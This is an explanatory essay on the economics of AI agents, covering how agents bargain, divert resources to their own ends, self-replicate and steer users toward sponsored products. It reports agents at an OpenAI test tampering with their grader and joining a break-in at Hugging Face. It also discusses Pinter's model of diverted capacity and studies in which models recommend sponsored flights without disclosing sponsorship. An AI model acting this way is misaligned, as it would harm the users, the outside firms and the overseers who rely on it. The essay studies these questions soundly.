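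A better agent seems to help most against a weaker version of itself. In Anthropic's *Project Deal* in December 2025, Claude agents traded employees' belongings for them in an office marketplace. Practical Ecommerce reports that agents running on Opus earned $2.68 more per sale and paid $2.45 less per purchase than agents running on Haiku, a smaller and weaker model. For identical items, Opus sellers got $3.64 more on average. In Liang and Xu's experiment, replacing GPT-5.2 with the weaker GPT-5-mini on the buying side lowered the buyer's share only from 37.9% to 35.2%.

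When models from different providers negotiate, the more capable model doesn't always keep more of the gain. Alibaba's best model was highly capable, yet it kept only 27% of the gain when it sold to other providers' models, while Google's kept 48%. Capability mattered more for avoiding losses. The weakest models in the experiment accepted contracts that lost money for one side in 19.2% of negotiations, compared with 0.6% for the middle group and none for the best. A simple profit check before signing would prevent most of these mistakes, so a firm may not need the best model to avoid them.

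Most online shops charge everyone the same price and don't haggle. If enough agents push that price down, people without agents pay less too, as in the app example. In a negotiation, each person gets only what her own agent can win, so people with weak agents or none would have the most to lose if shops began to replace fixed prices with individual deals.

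## Agents that pursue ends of their own

An agent that misjudges what its principal wants is still trying to buy for her, but an agent may instead use her money or computing time for a goal of its own. Both kinds of spending affect prices in the same way. In the market with two goods, the agents that overspent on A would have raised its price just as much if they had wanted A for themselves, because a market weights each preference by the money behind it.

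People whose agents misjudge what they want still receive the goods, and in that example they lost about 7%. If an agent instead keeps what it buys, its principal loses all the money spent. Whether anyone gains depends on whether satisfying an agent's preferences counts as a benefit, which economics can't settle.

Agents' own goals can be modest. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) describes a capability test at OpenAI in which about 1,200 agents spent much of their effort on understanding, fooling or tampering with the system that graded them. About 700 of them took part in a break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI had no use for a falsified score, and the break-in harmed an outside company.

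### A model of diverted computing time

In *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline*, Pinter (2026) asks whether ordinary market prices would restrain such agents. In his general equilibrium model, each firm owns a fixed amount of AI capacity, A, and hands it to an agent. The agent puts an amount a into useful work and diverts the rest, b, to raising a "proxy score", such as a mark for passing a test without solving the problem behind it. The owner knows the agent values this score but can't control how the agent uses the capacity. After the agent has divided the capacity, the owner hires workers and the firm produces its goods.

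The agent maximises

mΠ(a) + ψ log(1 + b/b₀)

where Π(a) is the firm's profit, m is the fraction of profit that people can expect to keep after any economy-wide loss, and ψ is the weight the agent puts on the score. The constant b₀ determines how quickly extra diversion stops adding to the score. An agent that diverts anything does so until

mΠ′(a) = ψ / (b₀ + b)

The left side is the expected profit the firm loses when the agent diverts one more unit of capacity, and the right side is what that unit adds to the agent's score. If ψ is small enough, the profit is worth more to the agent even at b = 0, so it diverts nothing even though it has a bad goal.

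Suppose all agents now divert more, which leaves every firm with 10% less useful capacity. With fewer AI services to work alongside, employees produce less, so firms want fewer of them and the wage falls, by about 2% in Pinter's main numerical example. Cheaper labour makes the remaining useful capacity more profitable, which gives agents a reason to divert less.

Lower wages account for only a small part of this effect, however. In the same example, the profit from one more unit of useful capacity rises by about 8.8%, but it would rise by 7.3% even at the old wage because useful capacity has become scarcer. Pinter also assumes that the number of workers is fixed. If some people stopped working when pay fell, the wage would fall less and restrain agents less.

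### Why the same economy can end up in two places

Diversion can also harm other firms, as the break-in at Hugging Face did. Pinter assumes that total diversion, X, leads to a common loss with probability

q = 1 − e^(−ξX)

where ξ measures how dangerous diversion is. The loss leaves people with a fraction ρ of their income, so m = 1 − q + ρq. It reduces profits but leaves agents' scores alone. An agent that expects others to divert a lot therefore expects its firm to keep less profit, which makes its own score relatively more attractive.

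This feedback can be strong enough to make two very different outcomes self-fulfilling. The table shows both outcomes for Pinter's example. Its last three rows are calculated from his formulas.

| | Low diversion | High diversion |
|---|---|---|
| Capacity diverted | 3% | 87% |
| Chance of a common loss | 14% | 99% |
| Output before any loss, compared with no diversion | 99% | 66% |
| Expected consumption, compared with no diversion | 86% | 1.5% |

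A third equilibrium, at 35% diversion, is unstable. If agents expect slightly more diversion than that, they divert more still. The example is extreme because it assumes a common loss destroys 99% of output. Pinter uses it to show that two outcomes are possible, not that they are likely.

The weight ψ is 0.023 in this example. Both outcomes are possible when the weight is between about 0.017 and 0.027. High diversion is the only possible outcome above that range and is ruled out below it. Pinter doesn't model how an economy would move from one outcome to the other. If it tended to stay where it was, though, preventing high diversion would take a smaller change in agents' goals than reversing it.

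### Too much AI capacity, or too little

In the one-industry version of the model, owners install too much capacity when they can choose the amount. Each owner allows for diversion by its own agent but ignores how its expansion affects everyone else. When all owners expand, wages rise, so useful work becomes less profitable and agents divert more. The extra diversion makes a common loss more likely, which encourages still more diversion. In Pinter's example, owners install 1 unit of capacity, while human welfare would be highest at about 0.86.

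With two industries, owners can install too little capacity in one of them. Suppose software agents divert 61% of their capacity to their own ends, and agents in firms that make devices divert almost none. If device makers install more capacity, they produce more devices, so software becomes relatively scarce and its price rises. This makes useful work more attractive to the software agents. In Pinter's example, each extra unit of device capacity reduces total diversion by about 0.02 units, whereas each extra unit of software capacity raises it by 0.63.

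A charge on software firms' capacity would therefore raise welfare, but the same charge on device makers would lower it. The case for expanding device capacity disappears if buyers can easily replace one good with the other. The effect is also very small, and a government would need to know much more than anyone now does about how agents in each industry behave before it could set charges this way.

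### Parameters from AI models, and assumptions that matter

Pinter had no data on how strongly agents value such scores, so he questioned versions of Claude, Gemini, GPT and Grok three times each about an imaginary group of 10,000 British software firms. Their central answers imply that agents would divert between 1% and 6.6% of capacity, with a 0.1% to 1.3% chance of a common loss over a year. Each of the twelve cases has only one equilibrium. The feedback from common risk adds at most 0.13 percentage points to diversion.

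This is weak evidence that diversion is low. Low diversion was mostly an assumption in the models' answers, since nearly all of them included a direct estimate of how much capacity agents would divert if there were no common risk. The twelve answers are also not independent, because models share many errors, and they came from the kind of system whose conduct was in question. The more useful finding is that if diversion and common risk are both as small as the models estimated, the economy is far from the point where two outcomes become possible. Some of the models' worst cases were much grimmer, with a 68% chance of a common loss in one and an 83% chance in another.

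The two outcomes depend on the assumption that a common loss does not lower the agent's score. If the loss reduced profits and scores by the same proportion, agents would weigh profits against scores as before and the feedback would disappear, although diversion would still put other firms at risk. The assumption seems reasonable for a coding agent that is scored today on software that fails next year.

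The model also depends on agents caring about profit. If they valued only the score, they would divert everything, and no change in wages could stop them. There is evidence that AI models have consistent preferences, but much less evidence that they trade one goal against another in the way this equation requires.

Pinter also assumes that each agent is too small to affect wages or risk. A provider that controlled the agents of many firms would have a reason to divert more, because diversion reduces its clients' wage bills, and a reason to divert less, because diversion exposes all of them to common losses. Either effect could be larger.

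More automation can reduce diversion. In one variant of the model, workers' share of tasks falls from 65% to 55%. Wages then restrain agents less, but useful AI work becomes so much more profitable that the share of capacity agents divert falls from 11.4% to 6.6%. Workers' pay still falls by 11%.

### Machines that copy themselves

Pinter's agents have fixed goals. If agents can copy themselves, the goals that lead to the most copies may become more common, whatever anyone intended. Ely and Szentes (2024), in *Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence*, study an economy in which machines make both consumer goods and new machines. A machine's software has a single setting, h. The machine first makes h copies of itself, including the software, and then uses the rest of its output to make goods for people. Firms divide a fixed supply of electricity among the machines. People do best when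 h is 1, so that each machine only replaces itself.

Now suppose that copying errors create a few machines with a slightly higher h. If buyers can read the software, they will pay nothing for machines that copy themselves too much. A firm that owns one therefore earns little from its copies and gives it less electricity. The machine then makes fewer copies, and its line stops growing.

If buyers can't tell machines apart, every machine sells at the same price and receives the same amount of electricity. A machine with h = 1.01 leaves 1% more copies in each generation than a normal one, and its descendants gradually outnumber the normal ones.

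The most surprising case is the intermediate one, in which buyers measure how many copies a machine has made, but with some error. Suppose the error never exceeds 0.1 in either direction, is usually much smaller, and has a probability that falls steadily to zero at those limits. A normal machine never gives a reading above 1.1, so buyers can safely scrap all the copies from any machine that does.

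| Copies made per machine | Chance of detection | Growth per generation |
|---|---|---|
| 1.05 | 12.5% | −8.1% |
| 1.005 | 0.125% | +0.37% |

A machine that makes 5% too many copies dies out, but one that makes 0.5% too many spreads, because an excess ten times smaller is a hundred times less likely to be detected. There is therefore always some excess small enough to spread, and better measurement only makes it smaller. Ely and Szentes prove that unless buyers can identify the software perfectly, the only stable outcome is that machines make only machines and people consume nothing.

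Hadfield and Koh call this a stark failure of the first welfare theorem, which assumes that everyone knows what they are buying.

The proof requires that large measurement errors become steadily rarer as their size increases. If all errors up to 0.1 were equally likely, buyers would catch the machine with h = 1.005 in 2.5% of cases, and it would die out. The proof also doesn't establish how fast the faulty machines spread. At 0.37% growth per generation, they take about 185 generations to double in number.

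Another, more practical objection is that the model assumes machines inherit their software from one another, so errors accumulate. A firm that installs an AI system today normally gets a copy of a file that the developer keeps, and an error in one copy doesn't pass to the next. The model would become more relevant if AI systems began to train or modify their successors without anyone checking the results against an original.

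### Agents that police one another

In *Interactive Alignment*, Chassang (2026) models agents under no human control and asks whether they could police one another's treatment of people. Half of the agents grow barley and half grow hops, and an agent needs a partner with the other crop to make beer. Each agent then decides how much beer to send to people and how much to invest in expanding its farm. Agents that send less to people expand faster, so generosity to people tends to disappear.

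Chassang ran this game with 100 farms for 100 rounds, using an OpenAI model to make the decisions. Each farm followed a short list of written rules, which the model revised after every round. New farms inherited the rules of the farm that founded them. The table shows averages over ten runs for each set of starting rules.

| Starting rules | Share of beer sent to people | Beer sent to people | Successful trades |
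|---|---|---|---|
| Send at least half to people | 14% | 2,371 | 99% |
| Also refuse partners who don't share | 22% | 3,412 | 92% |
| Also refuse partners who aren't selective themselves | 27% | 3,472 | 76% |
| Relax these rules when few others share | 33% | 4,334 | 77% |

The strictest rules sent people hardly more beer than the simpler ban on selfish partners, because agents refused so many trades that they made less beer. Strict agents also grow more slowly than selfish ones once selfish agents exceed a third of the population. If a share u of agents are selfish, a strict agent finds a willing partner with probability 1 − u and uses half of its beer to expand, so its growth is proportional to 0.5(1 − u). A selfish agent trades only with other selfish agents but uses all of its beer to expand, so its growth is proportional to u.

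The flexible rules avoid this trap by making fewer demands, and smaller gifts, when generous agents are in decline. Sharing still declined under all four sets of rules, and under the first three it had fallen to about 6% by the last 20 rounds. Chassang deliberately sped up the process by replacing 40 farms in every round and often overwriting rules, so the simulation is a poor guide to how long sharing would last in practice. It also lets agents read each other's rules before they trade. Real agents usually can't do this, and a selfish one would have good reason to display generous rules that it doesn't follow.

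### When selection favours helpful agents

Lo and Zhao show that selection can also work in people's favour. Copies of the same model share software and computers, so they tend to fail together, and they may need people to restore them. Suppose one family of models works only for its own growth and doubles every normal year, while another puts some effort into helping people and grows by 50%. In one year out of five, a failure hits both families, and people restore half of the helpful family but only 5% of the selfish one. Over five years the selfish family shrinks to 2⁴ × 0.05 = 0.8 times its original size, while the helpful one grows to 1.5⁴ × 0.5, or about 2.5 times.

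This protection disappears if AI systems learn to restore themselves. If half of the selfish family survived each failure, it would grow eightfold over the same five years. People may also stop rewarding the helpful models, because checking which ones have helped takes effort and everyone benefits from other people's checks. A family of models can also remain somewhat helpful without being helpful enough for people to thrive.

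Some writers doubt that selection will make AI selfish. *The Selfish Machine* presents Anthony Zador and Yann LeCun's argument that AI has no reason to develop a drive for dominance, since AI did not arise through natural selection. Lo and Zhao reply, in effect, that selection has already begun, because people deploy some models widely and drop others. Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026) compares this selection to domestication. The comparison is reassuring only up to a point. Farmers could breed tamer animals because they could see which ones were aggressive. Buyers in Ely and Szentes's model economy also prefer well-behaved machines, but they fail to select for them because the worst trait is too slight to notice.

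### What patience does to ownership

So far, agents have used people's property. An agent that owned property could gain influence over markets by saving more than people do, without deceiving anyone.

Economists call the general idea market selection, meaning that trade gradually moves wealth towards traders with certain traits. Alvaro Sandroni in 2000, and Lawrence Blume and David Easley in 2006, worked out which traits matter when markets are complete, so that people can trade claims on every possible future event. Suppose traders have logarithmic utility, which means that a 1% rise in consumption is worth the same to a rich trader as to a poor one. Trader i multiplies the value of consumption by a discount factor βi for each year of delay. If i and j also agree about the probabilities of future events, their consumption satisfies

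(ci / cj next year) = (βi / βj) × (ci / cj this year)

An agent with a discount factor of 0.99 would spend 1% of its wealth each year, while people with a factor of 0.96 would spend 4%, so the agent's consumption would grow about 3.1% a year relative to theirs. If it started with 1% of all consumption, it would reach half after about 149 years. It would own half of all wealth sooner, after about 104 years, because it spends a smaller share of its wealth than people do.

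A patient agent can still fall behind other traders if it makes bad bets. Suppose one event each year has even odds, but the agent believes the odds are 65 to 35. Betting on this belief would cost it about 4.6% a year compared with a well-informed trader, more than it gains from patience. But Blume and Easley found that when markets are incomplete, traders with accurate beliefs don't always win.

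A falling share need not make people poorer. If the economy grows by 2% a year, people consume nearly ten times as much after 149 years as they did at the start. Their consumption begins to fall about two decades later, once the agent accounts for about 64% of the total. If growth stays above 3.1%, their consumption never falls, although their share still shrinks towards zero.

The example assumes that an AI system would save patiently for itself, which nobody has shown. Long-lived savers such as university endowments already exist, and they have not taken over the economy. An annual tax of about 3% on the agent's wealth would also cancel its advantage in this example.

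### Whether AI systems should own property

The best-known case for letting AI systems own property is Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein's *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2024). Salib and Goldstein consider AI systems whose goals conflict with people's. If people can shut down such a system at any time, and it has no legal way to pursue its goals, each side may do best to act against the other first. Salib and Goldstein propose letting AI systems own property, make enforceable contracts and sue for damages. Both sides could then gain from trading repeatedly, and both would lose those gains in a conflict.

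Patience strengthens this argument, because the same trait that lets an AI system accumulate wealth also gives it more reason to keep its agreements. Suppose a system earns $10 a year from honest trade and would lose that income for good if it stole. With a discount factor of 0.99, its future earnings are worth $990 to it, so a theft of $500 isn't worthwhile. With a factor of 0.96, they are worth only $240, so the theft is worthwhile.

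Ownership could also make it easier to compensate victims, since a system with assets can pay for damage it causes. But Joanna Bryson, Mihailis Diamantis and Thomas Grant argue in *Of, for, and by the People* (2017) that companies could use AI systems with legal personhood to escape liability. A firm could assign a risky business to a system with few assets, and anyone the system harmed could recover little by suing. Requiring each system to hold insurance or a minimum amount of capital would reduce this problem, as similar rules do for drivers and banks.

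The objection that trade keeps the peace only while both sides need it is harder to answer. In Lo and Zhao's analysis, helpful models lose their advantage once AI systems can recover without people, and owning servers and power plants is one way for a system to reach that point. By then it might also own too much for a court to take away easily. The case for ownership is therefore strongest for systems whose goals already conflict with people's but that still depend on people. Giving property to a system without such goals solves no problem and creates a saver whose interests may later diverge from everyone else's.

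Banning AI systems from owning wealth also does not keep them from controlling it. An agent that manages a pension fund or a company's budget already decides what to buy with money that legally belongs to someone else. Pinter's agents own nothing, but in his worst case they divert 87% of the capacity they manage.

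## What keeps agents loyal to the people they act for

Collison suspects that loyalty to the consumer will be the winning strategy for companies that provide agents. Whether he is right depends on how much a provider can earn by steering its users and how many users it would lose by doing so.

Suppose a provider earns an extra $3 by steering an order to a seller that pays it, and loses $200 in future profit when a user leaves. Steering loses money only if it has more than a 1.5% chance of driving the user away. If users notice 5% of the time and half of those who notice leave, the chance is 2.5%, so the provider loses $5 on average to gain $3. But if leaving is so inconvenient that only one in five of those who notice leave, the chance is 1% and steering is profitable. It is also profitable if only 1% of users notice, even if half of them leave. And users have little reason to leave if every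 other provider steers them too. So competition keeps providers loyal only if users can detect disloyalty, switch easily and find a provider that treats them better.

People punish sellers when they notice they could have paid less. *When Pricing Agents Meet Buying Agents* (Xie, 2026) cites a field experiment by Anderson and Simester on customers who had recently bought an item that the seller later discounted. Seeing deeper discounts reduced these customers' later orders by 14.8% over 28 months, and the most valuable customers reacted most strongly. These customers could see the lower price, but a user whose agent picks an overpriced product may have nothing to compare it with.

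### Twenty-three models and a sponsored flight

In *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) at Princeton and the University of Washington tested how readily models steer users when a company asks them to. In the main experiment, each model played the assistant on a flight-booking site that earned commissions from three airlines. The site's standing instructions encouraged but did not require the model to favour these airlines. A user then asked for a flight from New York to Mumbai, and the model had to recommend either a cheap flight or a broadly similar sponsored one that cost nearly twice as much.

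The researchers chose the sponsors at random in each trial, so a preference for particular airlines could not explain the results. They ran 100 trials for each combination of model, level of reasoning and type of user. Of the 23 models, 18 recommended the sponsored flight more than half the time.

In a second experiment, the user asked to book with an airline that was not a sponsor, but most models still often brought up a sponsored flight. The table shows how often five models recommended the sponsored flight in the main experiment, and how often they failed to mention the sponsorship when they brought up a sponsored flight in the second.

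| Model | Recommended the sponsored flight | Did not mention the sponsorship |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 83% | 37% |
| Qwen3 Next | 70% | 69% |
| GPT-5.1 | 50% | 89% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 37% | 70% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 28% | 98% |

Claude Opus 4.5 recommended the sponsored flight least often but was the least open about sponsorship, while Grok showed the opposite pattern. A single loyalty score would hide this difference. Not disclosing sponsorship isn't necessarily deceptive, since the instructions did not ask for disclosure and a real site could add its own label. The researchers found no false statements about the flights themselves.

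Models inferred users' wealth from details such as occupation. On average, they recommended the sponsored flight to 64% of well-off users and 49% of poorer ones. An extra $600 matters less to a rich person, but the sponsored flight offered these users no added benefit for the higher price.

To find out what the models were responding to, Wu and colleagues told them the user's wealth and the site's commission rate. They then modelled the log-odds of a sponsored recommendation as

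α + β(cₙ − cₛ)/w + γrcₛ

where cₙ is the price of the ordinary flight, cₛ the price of the sponsored one, w the user's wealth and r the commission rate. The model's underlying tendency to recommend sponsored flights is α, while β is the weight it gives to the user's extra cost and γ the weight it gives to the site's income. Most models responded to the user's cost, and fewer responded consistently to the commission. They seem to have been following an instruction, with some regard for the harm it did, more than trying to maximise the site's profit. But some models recommended the sponsored flight so often that a higher commission could hardly have made a difference.

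Telling a model to serve only the customer usually helped, but GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini generally recommended the sponsored flight more often after this instruction, in some cases more than 90% of the time. In another test, a user in financial trouble asked for advice, and the instructions encouraged the model to promote payday lenders when necessary for the user's benefit. Claude Opus 4.5 almost never promoted them, while the other nine models did so at least 60% of the time.

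These models are about a year old, and the researchers wrote the instructions themselves. The assistant also belonged to the booking site, so it resembled a shop's sales clerk more than a personal agent. The study shows that a company can easily turn most of these models against their users, but it doesn't show how often companies do this or whether human travel agents would have been more likely to resist.

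Users may be able to protect themselves with little effort. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) reports a follow-up with ten open models and two from OpenAI. A user's request for a table, written in about thirty tokens (words or parts of words), cut sponsored recommendations 47-fold on average in the open models and to zero in the OpenAI models. The table puts the two prices side by side, which makes an expensive recommendation hard to justify. But users who don't suspect their agent of favoring sponsors have no reason to ask for one.

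### Whether advertising stays out of the answers

AI providers are beginning to earn money from advertising, according to *Avis n° 26-A-05* (2026), an advisory opinion on AI agents from France's competition authority, the Autorité de la concurrence. OpenAI started testing adverts in ChatGPT in February 2026, for American adults on its free and Go plans. It first charged advertisers $60 per thousand views, but the price had fallen to $25 by April. It charges $3 to $5 per click, so the $3 in the earlier example is realistic.

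OpenAI says that a separate system displays the adverts and that they do not influence ChatGPT's answers. Another provider told the authority that its adverts technically could not affect answers. If these claims are right, the model never learns who is paying, and adverts can't bias it in the way that the booking site's instructions did. The flight study is consistent with these claims and shows why the separation matters.

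The authority found no similar assurance about partnerships, in which a provider makes a commercial deal with a company whose products its agent may recommend. The separation also does not cover businesses that build their own assistants on these models and write their own instructions, as the booking site did. Adverts can reach an agent through the outside tools it uses as well, and *Ads for Agents* (2026) tries to measure the servers that deliver them.

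Users may also not notice where an answer ends and an advert begins. Companies are testing a format in which clicking an advert opens a conversation with the advertiser, which then makes personalised offers. The authority warns that people may mistake these offers for the agent's own recommendations.

Some providers are trying to win users by being loyal to them, as Collison would expect. Perplexity stopped testing adverts in early 2026 because it feared losing users' trust, and Anthropic said it would keep Claude free of them. But these companies still have to pay for their free users, and the most widely used chatbot in France is the one that now tests adverts. A provider without adverts can still earn commissions, so the absence of adverts is only partial evidence of loyalty.

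### Concentration and the cost of leaving

OpenAI, Google and Anthropic together had more than 84% of the world market for AI agents in May 2026, according to Sensor Tower figures cited by the Autorité de la concurrence. But Meta's Muse led in purchases on Forter's network within three months of its launch. So a newcomer can grow very quickly, at least if its owner already has billions of users.

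A new company can build an agent fairly easily by renting a model or using an open one, but reaching users is harder. Microsoft can put its agent in Office, Google in Android and Meta in WhatsApp, and these built-in agents often have better access to users' files and messages than outside ones. Meta also barred rival assistants from WhatsApp until the European Commission ordered it in June 2026 to readmit them while an investigation continues.

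Many people already use several agents, because most have a free version. This makes it easier to compare agents and leave a bad one. But a user who switches loses her past conversations and everything the old agent has learned about her. A firm may also have to retrain its staff and connect the new agent to its software. Claude and Gemini now offer a partial solution. The user asks her old agent to write down what it knows about her, then pastes the answer into the new one. The authority points out that the old provider could block such requests. The method also doesn't keep both agents up to date for someone who uses two.

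An agent needs a lot of information about its principal to choose well for her, but the more it has, the more she loses by leaving. An agent that has served someone loyally for years is therefore the one that could most easily steer her without driving her away. The authority recommends that users be able to take their data with them without a significant loss of information or function, which would make leaving easier.

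Detecting disloyalty is probably the hardest of the three conditions to meet. An agent typically shows only a few offers, while a search engine shows about ten links on its first page. *AI agents*, the English summary of the authority's opinion, warns that providers could use their control over what users see to steer demand.

An agent's citations are not much help either. The trade publication PPC Land describes a test in which the authority put 550 shopping questions to ChatGPT and Gemini. ChatGPT consulted Reddit for 87% of the questions about finding products but cited it in only 1% of its answers. The authority says the test was too small to be conclusive, but a gap this large suggests that users often can't see what shaped a recommendation.

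### Shops that admit agents and shops that block them

Even a loyal agent can buy only from shops that allow it to. Some retailers want agents' business. Shopify, which runs online stores for other companies, gives ChatGPT access to eligible merchants' products with no extra work for the merchants. Walmart, Target, Etsy and Wayfair helped Google develop a common standard for agent purchases. Amazon, by contrast, sent Perplexity a cease-and-desist letter in October 2025 over its agent's shopping on Amazon, and the dispute went to a federal court in California.

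Adoption has been slow even among shops that don't object. PPC Land reports that a scan of more than three million websites had found Google's standard on only 26 by May 2026, four months after its launch. When Walmart tried letting customers pay inside ChatGPT, it reportedly made sales at about a third of the rate it got from ordinary links to its site.

Shops have other reasons to hesitate. When an agent does the browsing, the shop no longer sees what the customer looked at, so it can't tailor its suggestions or range as well. An agent that ignores sponsored listings also threatens the money a shop earns from them. A large retailer might therefore admit only agents that accept its rankings, or favour its own assistant, which would put the agents most loyal to their users at a disadvantage.

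The Autorité de la concurrence recommends open standards for agent purchases that no dominant company controls. Small shops and new agents then wouldn't have to negotiate a separate connection each time they deal with each other. But shops wouldn't be obliged to use the standards. Forcing them to admit every agent would also cause problems, because they have legitimate reasons to turn some away, such as preventing fraud.

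### Legal duties of disclosure and loyalty

Existing law deals mainly with disclosure. The European Union's Digital Services Act requires online platforms to label adverts and tell users who is behind them and why they are seeing them. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) treats it as deceptive to present a ranking as objective when payments determine the order, and it brought such a case against the comparison site LendEDU in 2020. Wu and colleagues argue that a model that hides sponsorship could break the same rules. Companies also can't always avoid responsibility by blaming their software. Air Canada, for example, had to honour a refund policy that its chatbot had made up.

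Disclosure helps only if people act on it. A user who reads "sponsored" next to a $1,400 flight still doesn't know that a $700 one exists. An agent may also buy without showing her anything, so she never sees the label.

A duty of loyalty would go further and require the agent to put its principal's interests first. This would cover the hidden $700 flight, but would be hard to enforce for less obvious choices. To decide whether an agent should have bought the quiet vacuum cleaner, a court would need to know how much this buyer minded noise and whether the agent could have found out. A simpler rule would stop providers from taking commissions that depend on which product the user buys. Britain has banned such commissions for most retail investment advice since 2013. A similar ban for AI agents would remove one motive for steering users, but it would not stop a provider from promoting its own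 products or prevent honest mistakes.

New laws take time, and the market changes within months. France's Autorité de la concurrence therefore recommends fully enforcing existing rules and using guidance before legislation. Britain's Competition and Markets Authority published a report in March 2026 on how agents could affect consumers.

### Audits by outsiders

A single user can't easily tell whether her agent is steering her, but a researcher can send it thousands of requests and vary only the commission. When the results are published, users can learn about steering that almost none of them could have noticed alone. In the earlier example, an audit that raised the chance of detection from 1% to 5% would make steering unprofitable if half of the users who found out still left.

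The tools for this are at an early stage. *TourMart* (2026) presents an instrument for measuring how far commissions steer AI travel agents. So far it plans tests with only two families of models, Qwen and Llama, and it leaves for later a study of whether people find the agents' messages realistic. The French authority wants PEReN, a government unit that analyses digital platforms, to run experiments on agents as well.

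An audit shows only how an agent behaved on the day of the test. An update can change an agent's choices overnight, as one did in Allouah and colleagues' mock shop, so auditors would need to repeat their tests after every major update. Auditors also usually test with invented users, but an agent may treat a real user differently after a year of conversations. A dishonest provider could also try to recognise the auditors and have its agent behave better for them.

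Even honest researchers can struggle to check each other's results. *Just Ask for a Table* reports that published rates were hard to reproduce from a paper's description alone, partly because a model may answer the same question differently each time. Auditors whose work providers or regulators rely on would need to publish their exact prompts and settings.

### Proof that an agent followed its mandate

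A principal could demand proof of what its agent did instead of testing the agent from outside. Xie distinguishes several kinds of proof. One shows what the principal authorised, such as a spending limit. Another shows which types of data the agent used, and a third shows that it applied the agreed rule to those data. A record can also link later feedback to a particular purchase. A claim about a price may need the first three together, so their gaps compound. If each covers 90% of what it should, together they cover 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 73%.

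Such proof protects a buyer from an agent that breaks its instructions, but it doesn't show that the product suited her, because the instructions may have left something out. An agent could show that it obeyed the instruction to find a good vacuum cleaner for under $200, even though it never asked her about noise.

Two agents can also prove that they behaved fairly and still fail to trade. In Xie's model, the seller's agent must leave the buyer a share η of the product's value, and the buyer's agent must secure her a share σ. If the two agents estimate the value at mₛ and m_b respectively, they can trade only if

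(1 − η)mₛ ≤ (1 − σ)m_b

Suppose both shares are 25%. The seller's agent estimates that the product is worth $120 to the buyer, so it asks for $90. The buyer's agent estimates $100 and will pay no more than $75. If the product is actually worth $100 to the buyer and costs $50 to supply, the two sides miss out on a $50 gain because they don't trade, even though both followed the same rule. Proof that the seller kept to its rule wouldn't help, but evidence of why its agent estimated $120 might, if it persuaded the buyer's agent to raise its own estimate.

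That kind of evidence can also hurt buyers, because sellers can use it to justify higher prices. Xie finds that sellers may therefore provide too much verification when it helps them extract more from buyers, and too little when most of the benefit goes to buyers, who no longer have to check the offer themselves.

Where proof is available, it could make agents more useful as well as safer. A principal who can't tell how the other side's agent works will tend to give her own agent rigid limits, which block good trades. If she can verify the other agent's rule, she can give her own agent more freedom.

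### Paying for results and asking first

Another remedy is to pay the agent in a way that makes loyalty profitable. But giving it a share of what it saves the buyer can reward it for choosing the worse purchase. Suppose the agent earns 10% of the discount from the list price and is choosing between two vacuum cleaners. The quiet one is reduced from $160 to $150 and is worth $200 to the buyer, so she would gain $50. The loud one is reduced from $200 to $125 and is worth $140 to her, so she would gain only $15. But the agent earns $1 for the quiet one and $7.50 for the loud one. Sellers would also learn to inflate their list prices.

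Paying the agent only if the buyer still has the product after a month would deter the worst choices but not mediocre ones, since people often keep a product that is good enough, especially if they never learn that a better one existed. A flat subscription gives the provider no reason to favor one product over another, but it also gives the provider little reason to pay for a thorough search. The best scheme probably depends on the purchase. Payment by results should work better for a flight with fixed dates, where price matters most, than for a sofa.

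Some choices that look disloyal are guesses about what the principal wants, and an agent can avoid those by asking. It should ask when the chance of a mistake times the cost of the mistake exceeds the trouble of answering. Suppose an agent is buying a machine and thinks there is a 30% chance that its principal cares about noise. If a loud machine would leave her $60 worse off in that case, buying one without asking costs her $18 on average, so a ten-second question is clearly worthwhile. For toothpaste, a 10% chance of a 50-cent mistake costs her only 5 cents on average, so the question is probably not worthwhile.

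However, an agent has to detect its own uncertainty before it can ask about it. The agents in Visa's test that never asked about the games console presumably had no sign that it mattered. Asking too many questions would also use up the time an agent is supposed to save.

A disloyal agent can use questions to sell. When the models in the flight study brought up a sponsored airline the user hadn't asked about, they were in effect asking her to reconsider. The FTC has objected to websites that repeat such prompts until people give in. A question that names no product, such as whether noise matters, is harder to abuse than one that asks whether the buyer wants to see a particular vacuum cleaner.
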